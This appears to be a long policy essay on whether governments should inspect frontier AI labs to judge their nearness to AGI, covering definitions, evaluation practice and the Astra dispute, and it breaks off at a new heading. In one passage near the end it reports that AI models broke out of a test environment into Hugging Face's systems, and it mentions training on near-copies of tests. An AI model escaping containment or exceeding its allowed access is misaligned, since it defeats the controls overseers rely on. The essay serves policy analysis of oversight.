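# Should governments inspect AI labs to judge how close they are to general intelligence?

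## The proposal and the terms needed to discuss it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do. Several companies are trying to build it. Those that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Most of what outsiders know about their progress comes from the labs' own announcements, published test results and products. Some people want governments to inspect the labs directly instead of depending on what the labs disclose. Officials, or experts acting for them, would go into the labs, examine models and records, question staff, and judge for themselves how near each lab is to general intelligence.

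Industry leaders have already made the kind of claims that such an inspection would check. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by the research association AGI Society, compared the two statements and found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Shortly before the release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had travelled to a G20 meeting of commerce and technology ministers in North Carolina. He said there that people should "take our word for it" that much more capable models are coming soon, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*.

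Suppose one of those ministers asks an official at home whether Altman is right. The official can read Astra's system card, which is the report a lab publishes alongside a new model. She can also look up test scores and call colleagues in a government testing unit who had access to Astra for some days before the public did. But these sources all describe a finished model, while Altman was talking about its successors, and the evidence for those is inside OpenAI. So she can believe him, discount his claim because he is an executive with a product to sell, or tell the minister that she doesn't know.

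Direct inspection would let her visit the company with a few technical staff. She could run its newest unreleased model (one the lab has trained and may use internally but has not offered to the public) on tasks she chooses, read the internal results, and ask the researchers what the model still fails at. She would then write the minister a memo giving her verdict and how sure she is of it, and the dispute is over how useful that memo would be.

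The closest published recommendations stop somewhat short of inspection. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the US government and the public to see more of how far labs have automated their own AI research, mainly so that someone notices if the automation becomes dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues more generally against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on faith in institutions. Legislators who want an inside view call former lab employees as witnesses. Senator Josh Hawley, quoted in TIME's *AI in Focus*, welcomed such witnesses because they had seen the technology "firsthand" and had less interest than executives in painting a rosy picture. Unlike a former employee, an inspector would see what the lab has today and have a duty to report to a government.

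### How a frontier model comes about

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine how a program turns an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first.

In pretraining, the first stage, the lab's computers feed the program enormous quantities of text, computer code and other material. The program predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make similar predictions slightly better. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals, partly to avoid losing the whole run to a hardware failure and partly to test the model's progress. Comparing checkpoints shows when in the run an ability appeared and how quickly it grew.

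A newly pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, the lab trains it on examples of good answers, then has it attempt many tasks, such as fixing a faulty program or solving a math problem. A person or another program scores each attempt, and the lab adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers save checkpoints during post-training too, and they can make several finished models with different strengths from one pretrained model.

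Staff can start using a model as soon as it is good enough to help them, which may be well before its release. A lab may also keep a model for itself indefinitely. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI systems now write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, and that the companies have begun training models to do the rest of the research process. He put the chance that they succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Kokotajlo used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a small nonprofit, so he is a well-connected outsider to the labs' current practice. The labs' code histories and usage logs would directly show how much of the code AI writes.

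Release is the last stage, and most people see nothing of a model before then. The lab tests the model, adds safeguards, publishes a system card and opens access to customers. The public version may decline requests that the internal version would carry out. By this time the lab may be well into training the next model.

An inspector could look at any of these stages, and the date of the visit would affect what she learned.

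| Stage | What an inspector could examine | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Checkpoints, prediction error over time, computing power spent | What post-training will add |
| Post-training | Internal test scores, the tasks the lab trains on | Whether the gains carry over to other kinds of work |
| Internal use | Usage logs, code histories, interviews with staff | How much faster the research goes as a result |
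| Release | The finished model, its safeguards, the system card | What the lab has trained since |

### The vocabulary of testing

In an evaluation, researchers typically give a system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. For example, a tester might give a model a mock company network and record whether it breaks in. Some evaluations measure what a system can do, and others look for bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things nobody assigned. Evaluators also call a review of a company's safety procedures an evaluation.

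A benchmark is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so that people can compare models. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, puts a model into unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions and scores how well it works out what to do.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of. For example, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, tested the model Astra in two ways. According to the AGI Society, Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that passes tasks to a model and carries out its chosen actions) and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The model itself was the same in both tests. Both scores are valid, but an official who had only the lower one would brief her minister differently from an official who had only the higher one.

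Pre-release testing is evaluation by an outside body before the public can use a model. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models know about biology, had four business days to test Astra before its release. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. The practical purpose of the testing is to inform the decision about release. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle in which developers test, fix and test again before they decide whether to release a model. That decision can be sound even if nobody has assessed how close the lab is to AGI.

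### Capability, safety and proximity

People often treat three separate questions as one: how capable a model is, how safe it is, and how close its maker is to general intelligence.

A model's capability is what it can do when someone has elicited its best performance. Its safety depends on the harm it might do, through malicious use or its own misbehaviour, once the lab's precautions are in place. Either can change without the other. Training a model to refuse requests for help with hacking makes it safer to offer to the public, but it may still know as much about hacking as before. A fairly weak model can be unsafe if it has unrestricted access to a hospital's records and tends to delete data.

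A lab's proximity to general intelligence depends on where the lab is heading as well as on what it has. It can be expressed as the capability still missing, the time remaining, or the speed of approach. For example, two labs' best finished models might get identical scores on every benchmark, even though the first lab has run out of ideas that work and the second has a half-trained successor whose early checkpoints already beat its finished model. An inspector assessing proximity would find the second lab much closer, a difference that tests of the finished models would miss.

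Judging how close a lab is to AGI also requires first deciding what would count as AGI. The other two questions can be answered without that standard. For example, a tester can establish whether a model breaks into a network without defining general intelligence.

The official's memo shows why the separation matters in practice. Axios reported that OpenAI placed Astra at its "critical" level for cyber capability, the first of its models to be rated that high. This matters to a minister, who might reasonably ask who protects the electricity grid. But she can't infer from the rating whether Astra could run a law practice for a year or design a useful experiment in an unfamiliar field. A model could be extraordinary at breaking into computers and still be unable to do much of what people do at work.

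The questions do overlap. Any judgement about how close a lab is to general intelligence draws on capability results, and a few of the risks studied for safety bear on it directly. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* proposes that a US framework should chiefly address severe risks, and it lists "RSI progress" alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of making better AI systems. A government that measured RSI progress for safety reasons would learn something about how fast a lab might be advancing, but it would still have to work out what that speed implies about the lab's distance from general intelligence.

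### The bodies that recur, and what their access is for

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small unit at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that evaluates models under voluntary agreements with developers. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation in the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that tests leading models before and after release. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit evaluator that works with nonpublic models and says it takes no payment from AI companies other than free or discounted computing power. The US Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton,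 the director of national intelligence.

Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability; Kokotajlo described it to the senators as better than the best humans at everything, as well as faster and cheaper. In official US usage, "super intelligence" currently means the same as "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's note, explains that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told agencies to replace the old term with the new one, with the existing legal definition unchanged for now. The centre's new name is therefore no sign that anyone in government has found a lab to be close to AGI. The centre was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main role stayed more or less the same after that earlier change.

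The centre is currently weak. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials also said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. NIST has still announced guidance from the centre, under its new name, on handling incidents during training and evaluation, but such guidance gives outsiders no findings about any particular model.

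The White House told the Associated Press in November that Trump had formally established the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton has said it has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's role, which suggests a report in early 2027. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* relays the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, which calls for a review of AI risks, how the government hears about breaches and other incidents, and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. The reported tasks do not include judging how close any lab is to general intelligence.

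Most existing access to AI labs was created to answer questions about capability and safety. The American centre's evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that its 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for testing before and after deployment and for research into capabilities and security. The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September also focuses on safety. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and for models that hack or gain unintended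 access. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a stricter bill, now before Congress, that would require developers to show the National Security Agency their most powerful models before release. Those reviews would also focus on safety, checking whether the models could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The AI Security Institute's published remit comes about as close as any government body's to judging how near labs are to general intelligence. The institute studies how capable AI systems are at conducting their own AI research, and it reports privileged access to the way companies develop their models. NIST has tasked the American centre with assessing US and foreign systems and the state of international competition, which an ambitious director could read broadly enough to cover progress towards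 general intelligence. The US government reviewed Astra before release under a voluntary framework that can give officials up to 30 days with a model, but the White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios. Officials may have asked OpenAI how close it thinks it is to AGI, but if they did, the exchange is not public.

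## What it means to be close to general intelligence

A lab's answer to how close it is to general intelligence will depend on what it means by the term. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compared three of the best-known definitions and concluded that they measure three different quantities. If this is right, learning more about a model won't necessarily settle whether it is AGI.

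### The main definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that did all the world's office work but no nursing, cooking or plumbing might or might not qualify, depending on whether "most" is measured in jobs, hours or wages. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable also depends on labour markets, regulation and institutions. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which Johnson criticised for not specifying which humans, or what the systems are smarter at.

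In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. It grades how well a system performs and, separately, whether its abilities are narrow or general. Emerging AGI, as METR summarises it, matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks. Competent AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, Expert AGI reaches the 90th percentile, Virtuoso AGI reaches the 99th, and Superhuman AGI outperforms everyone. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the scale and lists the chess computer Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso system. Morris and colleagues put the language models of the time at Emerging. According to Aguilera Briones, they thought Competent AGI was closest to what most people had meant by AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, proposes a taxonomy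 of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take an educated person as the yardstick. To count as AGI, a system must have at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, which means both the breadth and the depth of that person's abilities. They took ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and adapted the tests that psychologists use for them. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

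| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

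The total can mislead, because a model could score 90% without being able to store long-term memories, and it would then have to learn its situation afresh in every session. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "amnesia" and recommend reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) varies how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones in the overall score. GPT-5's ordinary average is 57%, but its geometric mean (multiply the ten scores together, then take the tenth root) is zero because one of the ten scores is zero.

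The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* sets a much more demanding standard. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the AI must beat a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert in the institute's survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039.

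Commercial availability is a sensible condition for a forecasting question, since someone has to settle the question from public evidence. It would be a strange condition for an inspector, who would have to report that AGI did not exist even if she found an unreleased model that met every other requirement.

### Missing capability, time and speed

Even with an agreed definition, "close" can mean that little capability is missing, that little time remains, or that the lab is approaching quickly. Suppose an inspector could measure three invented labs, Ash, Birch and Cedar, on a scale where 100 points means AGI:

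| Lab | Points still missing | Points gained per year | Years left at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Birch | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| Cedar | 60 | 20 | 3 |

Suppose that, of three AI labs, Ash has the least left to build, Birch will finish first and Cedar is moving fastest. Each could truthfully claim to be the closest to AGI, because "closest" can mean any of these things.

The years in the last column are the missing points divided by the annual gain, which assumes that the gain stays the same. If Cedar's annual gain doubles every year, it gains 20 points in the first year and 40 in the second, and finishes at the same time as Birch. If Ash's last ten points are all for long-term memory and nobody there knows how to build it, the five-year estimate has no basis.

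The published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 have the same problem. The total rose by 30 points in about two and a half years, so a straight line through the two scores would reach 100% in early 2029. But three of the ten abilities didn't improve between the two models, and a straight line through the scores for storing long-term memories would stay at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues make no such projection, and said in October 2025 only that a score of 100% was unlikely within a year.

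The three senses also require different evidence. An inspector can observe missing capability in one visit, if her tests are good enough. She needs at least two observations to measure speed, from separate visits or from checkpoints the lab has kept. She can't observe time remaining, only forecast it. A minister will probably care about this forecast most, because he needs to know how long he has to prepare. The inspector should give it to him as a range and state her assumptions about speed.

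### The dispute over Astra

GPT-6 Astra got contradictory verdicts within days of its release, although the people giving them mostly agreed about what the model had done.

At the launch briefing for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said people might one day look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival, according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era".

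Brockman's verdict fits OpenAI's looser definition of AGI as systems generally smarter than humans better than it fits the charter's definition. To show that Astra meets the charter's definition, OpenAI would need evidence that it outperforms people at most valuable work. The company claimed state-of-the-art performance in areas such as computer use, software engineering and science. This is a claim that Astra beats other models, and it might still do worse than an experienced professional. Information Age reported that Sam Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, while suggesting that it was close or sort of here already.

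Jensen Huang of Nvidia gave no definition in September, but he had accepted one in March. The podcaster Lex Fridman asked him how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI had already been achieved, and added that Fridman hadn't required the company to stay that valuable (Fortune, 2026). Few researchers would accept this test, and Astra hasn't clearly passed it. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, called the idea of Astra building such a company "a hypothetical" in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026).

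ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, in its more favourable setup, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the benchmark's levels. ARC Prize still declined to call the model AGI, which it defines as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". The benchmark's games test only a small part of that ability. They have fixed rules and definite goals, which much ordinary work lacks. ARC Prize had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing Astra's results.

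Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objected first that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" for his claim, according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus did call Astra pretty impressive and noted multiple reports of a genuine advance, in a passage that the forum user gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*.

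Marcus, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others, uses the well-educated adult as his standard. He and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, have drawn up a list of ten demanding tasks. According to Roytburg, these include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay, so Forrester, a research and consulting firm, fairly complains that some of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence.

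Marcus's case doesn't depend on the screenplay, though. Forrester itself observed that Astra kept nothing it had learned while playing ARC-AGI-3 once the run ended. On the scale that Marcus co-wrote, Astra would probably lose most of the ten points for storing long-term memories, and a model needs every point to count as AGI. Forrester judged that Astra, despite the same limitation, was just good enough for the lowest of the four stages of AGI that Forrester had published in August 2025, and announced that "competent AGI" had arrived. Neither Marcus nor Forrester has made a factual mistake about Astra.

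The Forecasting Research Institute's standard would be the hardest for Astra to meet, because Astra would fail it by falling short in a single occupation. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find even trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

Aguilera Briones ran a more systematic version of this comparison. He applied several families of definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. He chose and scored everything himself, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the exercise illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. But he sensibly advises governments to ask, before adopting a definition, who wrote it and who profits from a particular verdict. Walsh made a similar point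 about OpenAI, which he thinks needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

### The expert panel in the Microsoft and OpenAI agreement

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI once provided for outsiders to check a declaration of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Under the clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so the companies needed a way to tell when that had happened. The news site The Information reported in 2024 that they had agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues object that profit is a poor test of AGI, since the iPhone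 has also made billions.

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration, OpenAI (2025) announced. A lot of money and technology depended on the result:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
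- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's programming interface on its Azure cloud, would last until AGI.

Microsoft's rights to models and products ran until 2032 in any case, and covered models built after AGI.

The panel's job was much narrower than a government inspector's would be. It would act only after OpenAI had declared AGI. It had no mandate to report that OpenAI was two years away from AGI or had reached it without announcing it. The announcement also did not specify who would sit on the panel, what definition they would apply or what they could examine inside the company.

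The panel probably no longer matters. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged, but in April they amended the agreement again. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a capped share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026). Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both interpret this phrase to mean the AGI clause is gone. That is a reasonable inference, but the announcement doesn't confirm it because it mentions neither AGI nor the panel.

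Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring and had rights to its confidential research. It was much better placed than most governments to judge OpenAI's progress, yet it agreed to terms that depended on a date instead of a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI. This is limited evidence that people with billions of dollars at stake would rather not depend on such a finding, since the companies were renegotiating many other terms at the same time and said they wanted more predictability.

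### Two hard cases

In a hypothetical lab, the best model trails the public leaders, misreads images and forgets everything between sessions. But models now do much of the lab's research, and an experiment that took the team a month last year takes a week.

Measured by the capabilities it still lacks, this lab is far from AGI under every definition above. An inspector who reported only that could badly mislead her minister, because the lab might still be the first to reach AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that can do all of AI research and development without people and produce markedly better systems. They point out that it could arrive before or after AGI. The lab in the example doesn't have such a system yet, but it may be moving toward one. The inspector should report the large gap and the high speed separately and be cautious about combining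 them into a date, because running experiments four times as fast won't bring AGI in a quarter of the time if the lab is short of chips or good ideas.

A model could pass every test an inspector brings, including tests of memory, and still fail at a job. For example, the lab might try it out as an accountant. The model might do each task well enough but spend days on a trivial discrepancy and keep ignoring the client's corrections, so that after six weeks the client asks for a human.

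Real systems have shown a milder form of this problem. R&D World describes research agents that had six days and budgets of $3,000 to produce scientific papers. They reviewed the literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' feedback. Reviewers rejected the papers. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Roytburg he had asked GPT-5.6, an older OpenAI model, to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to sit "babysitting it for three hours".

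If the imagined AI accountant passed every test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, it would be AGI by their definition, though they say their score doesn't directly predict automation. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition would exclude the model because of accountancy alone, and OpenAI's charter would exclude it if it fell short in most other jobs too. The economic definitions seem more useful here to a minister, who presumably wants to know what will happen outside the lab. The tests also probably missed an important ability, such as judging what is worth doing.

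The inspector would still have to find out why the model lost the job. The law might require a licensed person to sign the accounts, or the client might dislike dealing with a machine. In those cases the inspector would learn little about the model's intelligence from the failure.

### What an inspector could report instead

A government could avoid much of this trouble by telling its inspectors not to use the term "AGI" and to report on narrower things that they can observe. For example:

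| Marker | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|
| Lasting memory | Correct a mistake, then see a month later whether the model repeats it |
| Need for supervision | Count how often staff step in during a week of real work |
| Range of work | Ask practising professionals to grade its work in occupations that the government picks |
| Learning speed | Give it unfamiliar software and compare it with people who are also new to it |
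| Cost | Compare the running cost with a professional's pay for the same task |
| Rate of change | Repeat the same tasks on a checkpoint from six months earlier |

The list should also include the share of the lab's research that its own models do, though this is harder to measure than it looks.

Halperin prefers to judge by real interest rates (rates after inflation), which requires no inspection of labs. He argues that if investors expected AI to speed up economic growth dramatically, these rates would rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Rates have risen since 2021, but they are far below the roughly 10% that the boldest growth forecasts would imply. This is useful evidence about what investors believe. However, most investors haven't seen the labs' unreleased models, and the case for inspection depends on the possibility that seeing them would change investors'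 minds.

Replacing "AGI" with a list of markers has two drawbacks. The minister wanted to know whether Altman was right, and he can't tell from six measurements alone. Someone has to weigh them, and if the inspector doesn't, a less informed person in the minister's office will. Choosing the markers also means choosing a definition of AGI without having to defend it. An official who tests mainly accountancy and law has more or less adopted the definition in OpenAI's charter, while one who tests mainly memory and learning has adopted the psychologists' definition.

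A fixed list also covers only the tasks its writers thought of, but general intelligence is supposed to include tasks they didn't think of. Once a lab knows the list, it can train its models for those tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues say that companies sometimes train on material very similar to the tests, and they advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar but different ones.

The inspector can report the markers and then add a verdict under a named definition, which recovers some of what is lost when the markers are reported alone. For example, the report could say, "The model does not yet outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is OpenAI's own standard." The minister could use that answer, and OpenAI could dispute it only by challenging the evidence or the definition in its own charter.

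## The argument for sending officials to look

A minister can get a report on an unreleased model only if somebody lets an inspector see the model. Several authors and legislators have asked for this kind of access, mostly for safety reasons.

Wasil and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, come closest to asking for an inspection of progress. They suggest that a US agency regularly interview employees of frontier labs about the most impressive things the labs' AI can do, how much it speeds up their research, security risks, and safety plans. The government could also place auditors inside companies whose systems have major implications for national security. The aim is to detect emergencies early, but an official judging how close a lab is to general intelligence would also ask what its AI can do and how much it speeds up research.

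Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for Kokotajlo's nonprofit, wants Congress to set up a small joint committee for two years to investigate "what the labs are up to". The committee could subpoena lab leaders and obtain confidential information. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would create an evaluation program for advanced AI in the Department of Energy, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). In September 2026, Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to let federal cybersecurity agencies see the information they would need to assess its models, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. A 2024 op-ed in TIME argued that government needs to see into the labs so that a company developing AGI early doesn't catch society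 "flat-footed".

Nobody seems to have published a full case for officials to go into the labs and judge how near they are to AGI. The version here is a reconstruction from these and other authors. It has five premises:

1. Governments face decisions that depend on how close the labs are to AGI.
2. The best evidence about this exists inside the labs first.
3. Company statements and public results are no adequate substitute for that evidence.
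4. People with access would judge better than people without it.
5. The better judgement is worth what the inspection costs.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone could accept the first three and still think that the inspectors would misread what they saw, or that the government would misuse the findings. The first three can be tested here. The last two depend on what access officials can get and what they would find, so they are tested in the remaining sections.

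### Decisions that depend on the answer

The US government's voluntary pre-release reviews for national security risks are based on an executive order of 2 June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Ten days later, the administration suspended two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five Democratic senators later warned in a letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (*Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026) that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" government process could suddenly cut off American ones.

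Officials who suspend a model need to know what that model can do. How close labs are to general intelligence matters more to legislators. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027 and want to set guardrails on AI, but legislation moves much more slowly than the technology, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A law that takes two years to pass and put into effect will apply to models that nobody has trained yet, so legislators have to guess how capable those models will be.

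Diplomats need to know where their own country's labs stand. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) suggests that the United States and China exchange information about their large AI data centres and their labs' internal capabilities. Each could then judge whether the other was approaching something dangerous, and both could decide when to hold back together. A government would have little to share if it didn't know what its own labs had. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that is pessimistic about advanced AI, but his point would also hold for negotiators who are less worried about it.

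Emergency planners have to decide what to rehearse first. Wasil and colleagues want the government to have formal plans for specific AI scenarios and practise them. A model that helps criminals attack a water company calls for a different exercise from one that can do most of the company's work.

Labour policy also depends on timing. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* reports that in July 2026, 200 economists and AI leaders warned of "large-scale job displacement" and urged policymakers to act now. It complained that the signatories hadn't defined the guardrails they wanted. A retraining scheme that takes four years to build will come too late if AI can do most office work within two years. If AI that capable is 20 years away, the scheme will probably train people for the wrong jobs. Some British government staff already work on this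 question. UK AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) reports on interviews with experts about the remaining obstacles to AI that could automate most cognitive labour.

A decision depends on how close labs are to AGI only if a different verdict would lead to a different choice. Suppose that a government can prepare for AGI at a cost of $1 billion, and that being unprepared would cost it $10 billion if AGI arrives within three years. Suppose also that preparing prevents the whole loss and has no other benefit. Then preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance of AGI within three years is above 10%. If the minister already puts the chance at 30%, and an inspection might move his estimate to 15% or 60%, he should prepare either way, so the inspection would not change his decision.

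Now suppose the measure costs $5 billion, perhaps because it stops some profitable research. The break-even chance rises to 50%. The minister should stop the research at 60% but not at 30%, so the same inspection could change his decision.

The first premise is therefore strongest for expensive measures. Scripps News reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a regulator has written safety rules. A legislator deciding how to vote on it has good reason to find out how close the labs are. By contrast, Fist and colleagues chose their 23 recommendations partly because they would cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if AI never takes over much AI research. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, likewise asks for policies that are "robust to a wide range of possible scenarios". A government that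 followed this advice would have less need for inspections.

The government might still need an inspector later. If slowing the labs down becomes necessary, Fist and colleagues would have the government set thresholds at which automated AI research becomes severely risky, and give labs that cross one an incentive to move resources away from their riskiest research. Someone would have to check whether a lab had crossed a threshold.

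### Should policy follow harms instead of forecasts?

Some critics think governments shouldn't base policy on AGI at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have argued that AI changes the world as people deploy it, which takes time, so no single capability threshold will bring sudden effects. On this view, an official would learn more from hospitals and law firms than from a lab. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, says that talk of AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects their citizens.

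In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) worried more about what governments might do if they believed the forecasts. He was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who had predicted AGI by 2027. Kannegieter warned that leaders who think a contest for superintelligence will be over in three years can justify almost anything, including nationalising labs and restricting foreign researchers. That warning doesn't depend on his technical evidence, much of which is now out of date. For example, he wrote that language models can't reason, and cited a best score of 43% on an early set of ARC puzzles. Astra has since scored higher than that on the much harder ARC-AGI-3.

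But it depends on the first premise. Kannegieter says even a ten-year delay would change the right policy, because it would allow time for safety research and diplomacy. If so, a government has a strong reason to find out whether it has that time. His essay is a good argument against relying on a bad forecast, and an inspector who found a lab's progress unimpressive could help a minister resist one.

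Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer. They may well be right about labour policy, since an AI that can do accounting puts no accountants out of work until firms use it. The minister could use lab evidence to estimate the earliest date at which a job might be at risk, but he would need other evidence to estimate the likely date.

But some harms happen before deployment. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The public had no access to any of the versions involved, so a government that waits for harm from products on the market would have missed this. To respond, though, the government needed a prompt incident report and some idea of what the models could do. It didn't need to know how near OpenAI was to AGI. The first premise is true of some large, slow decisions,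 but many of the decisions people cite in its favour depend on narrower questions.

### The gap between internal and released models

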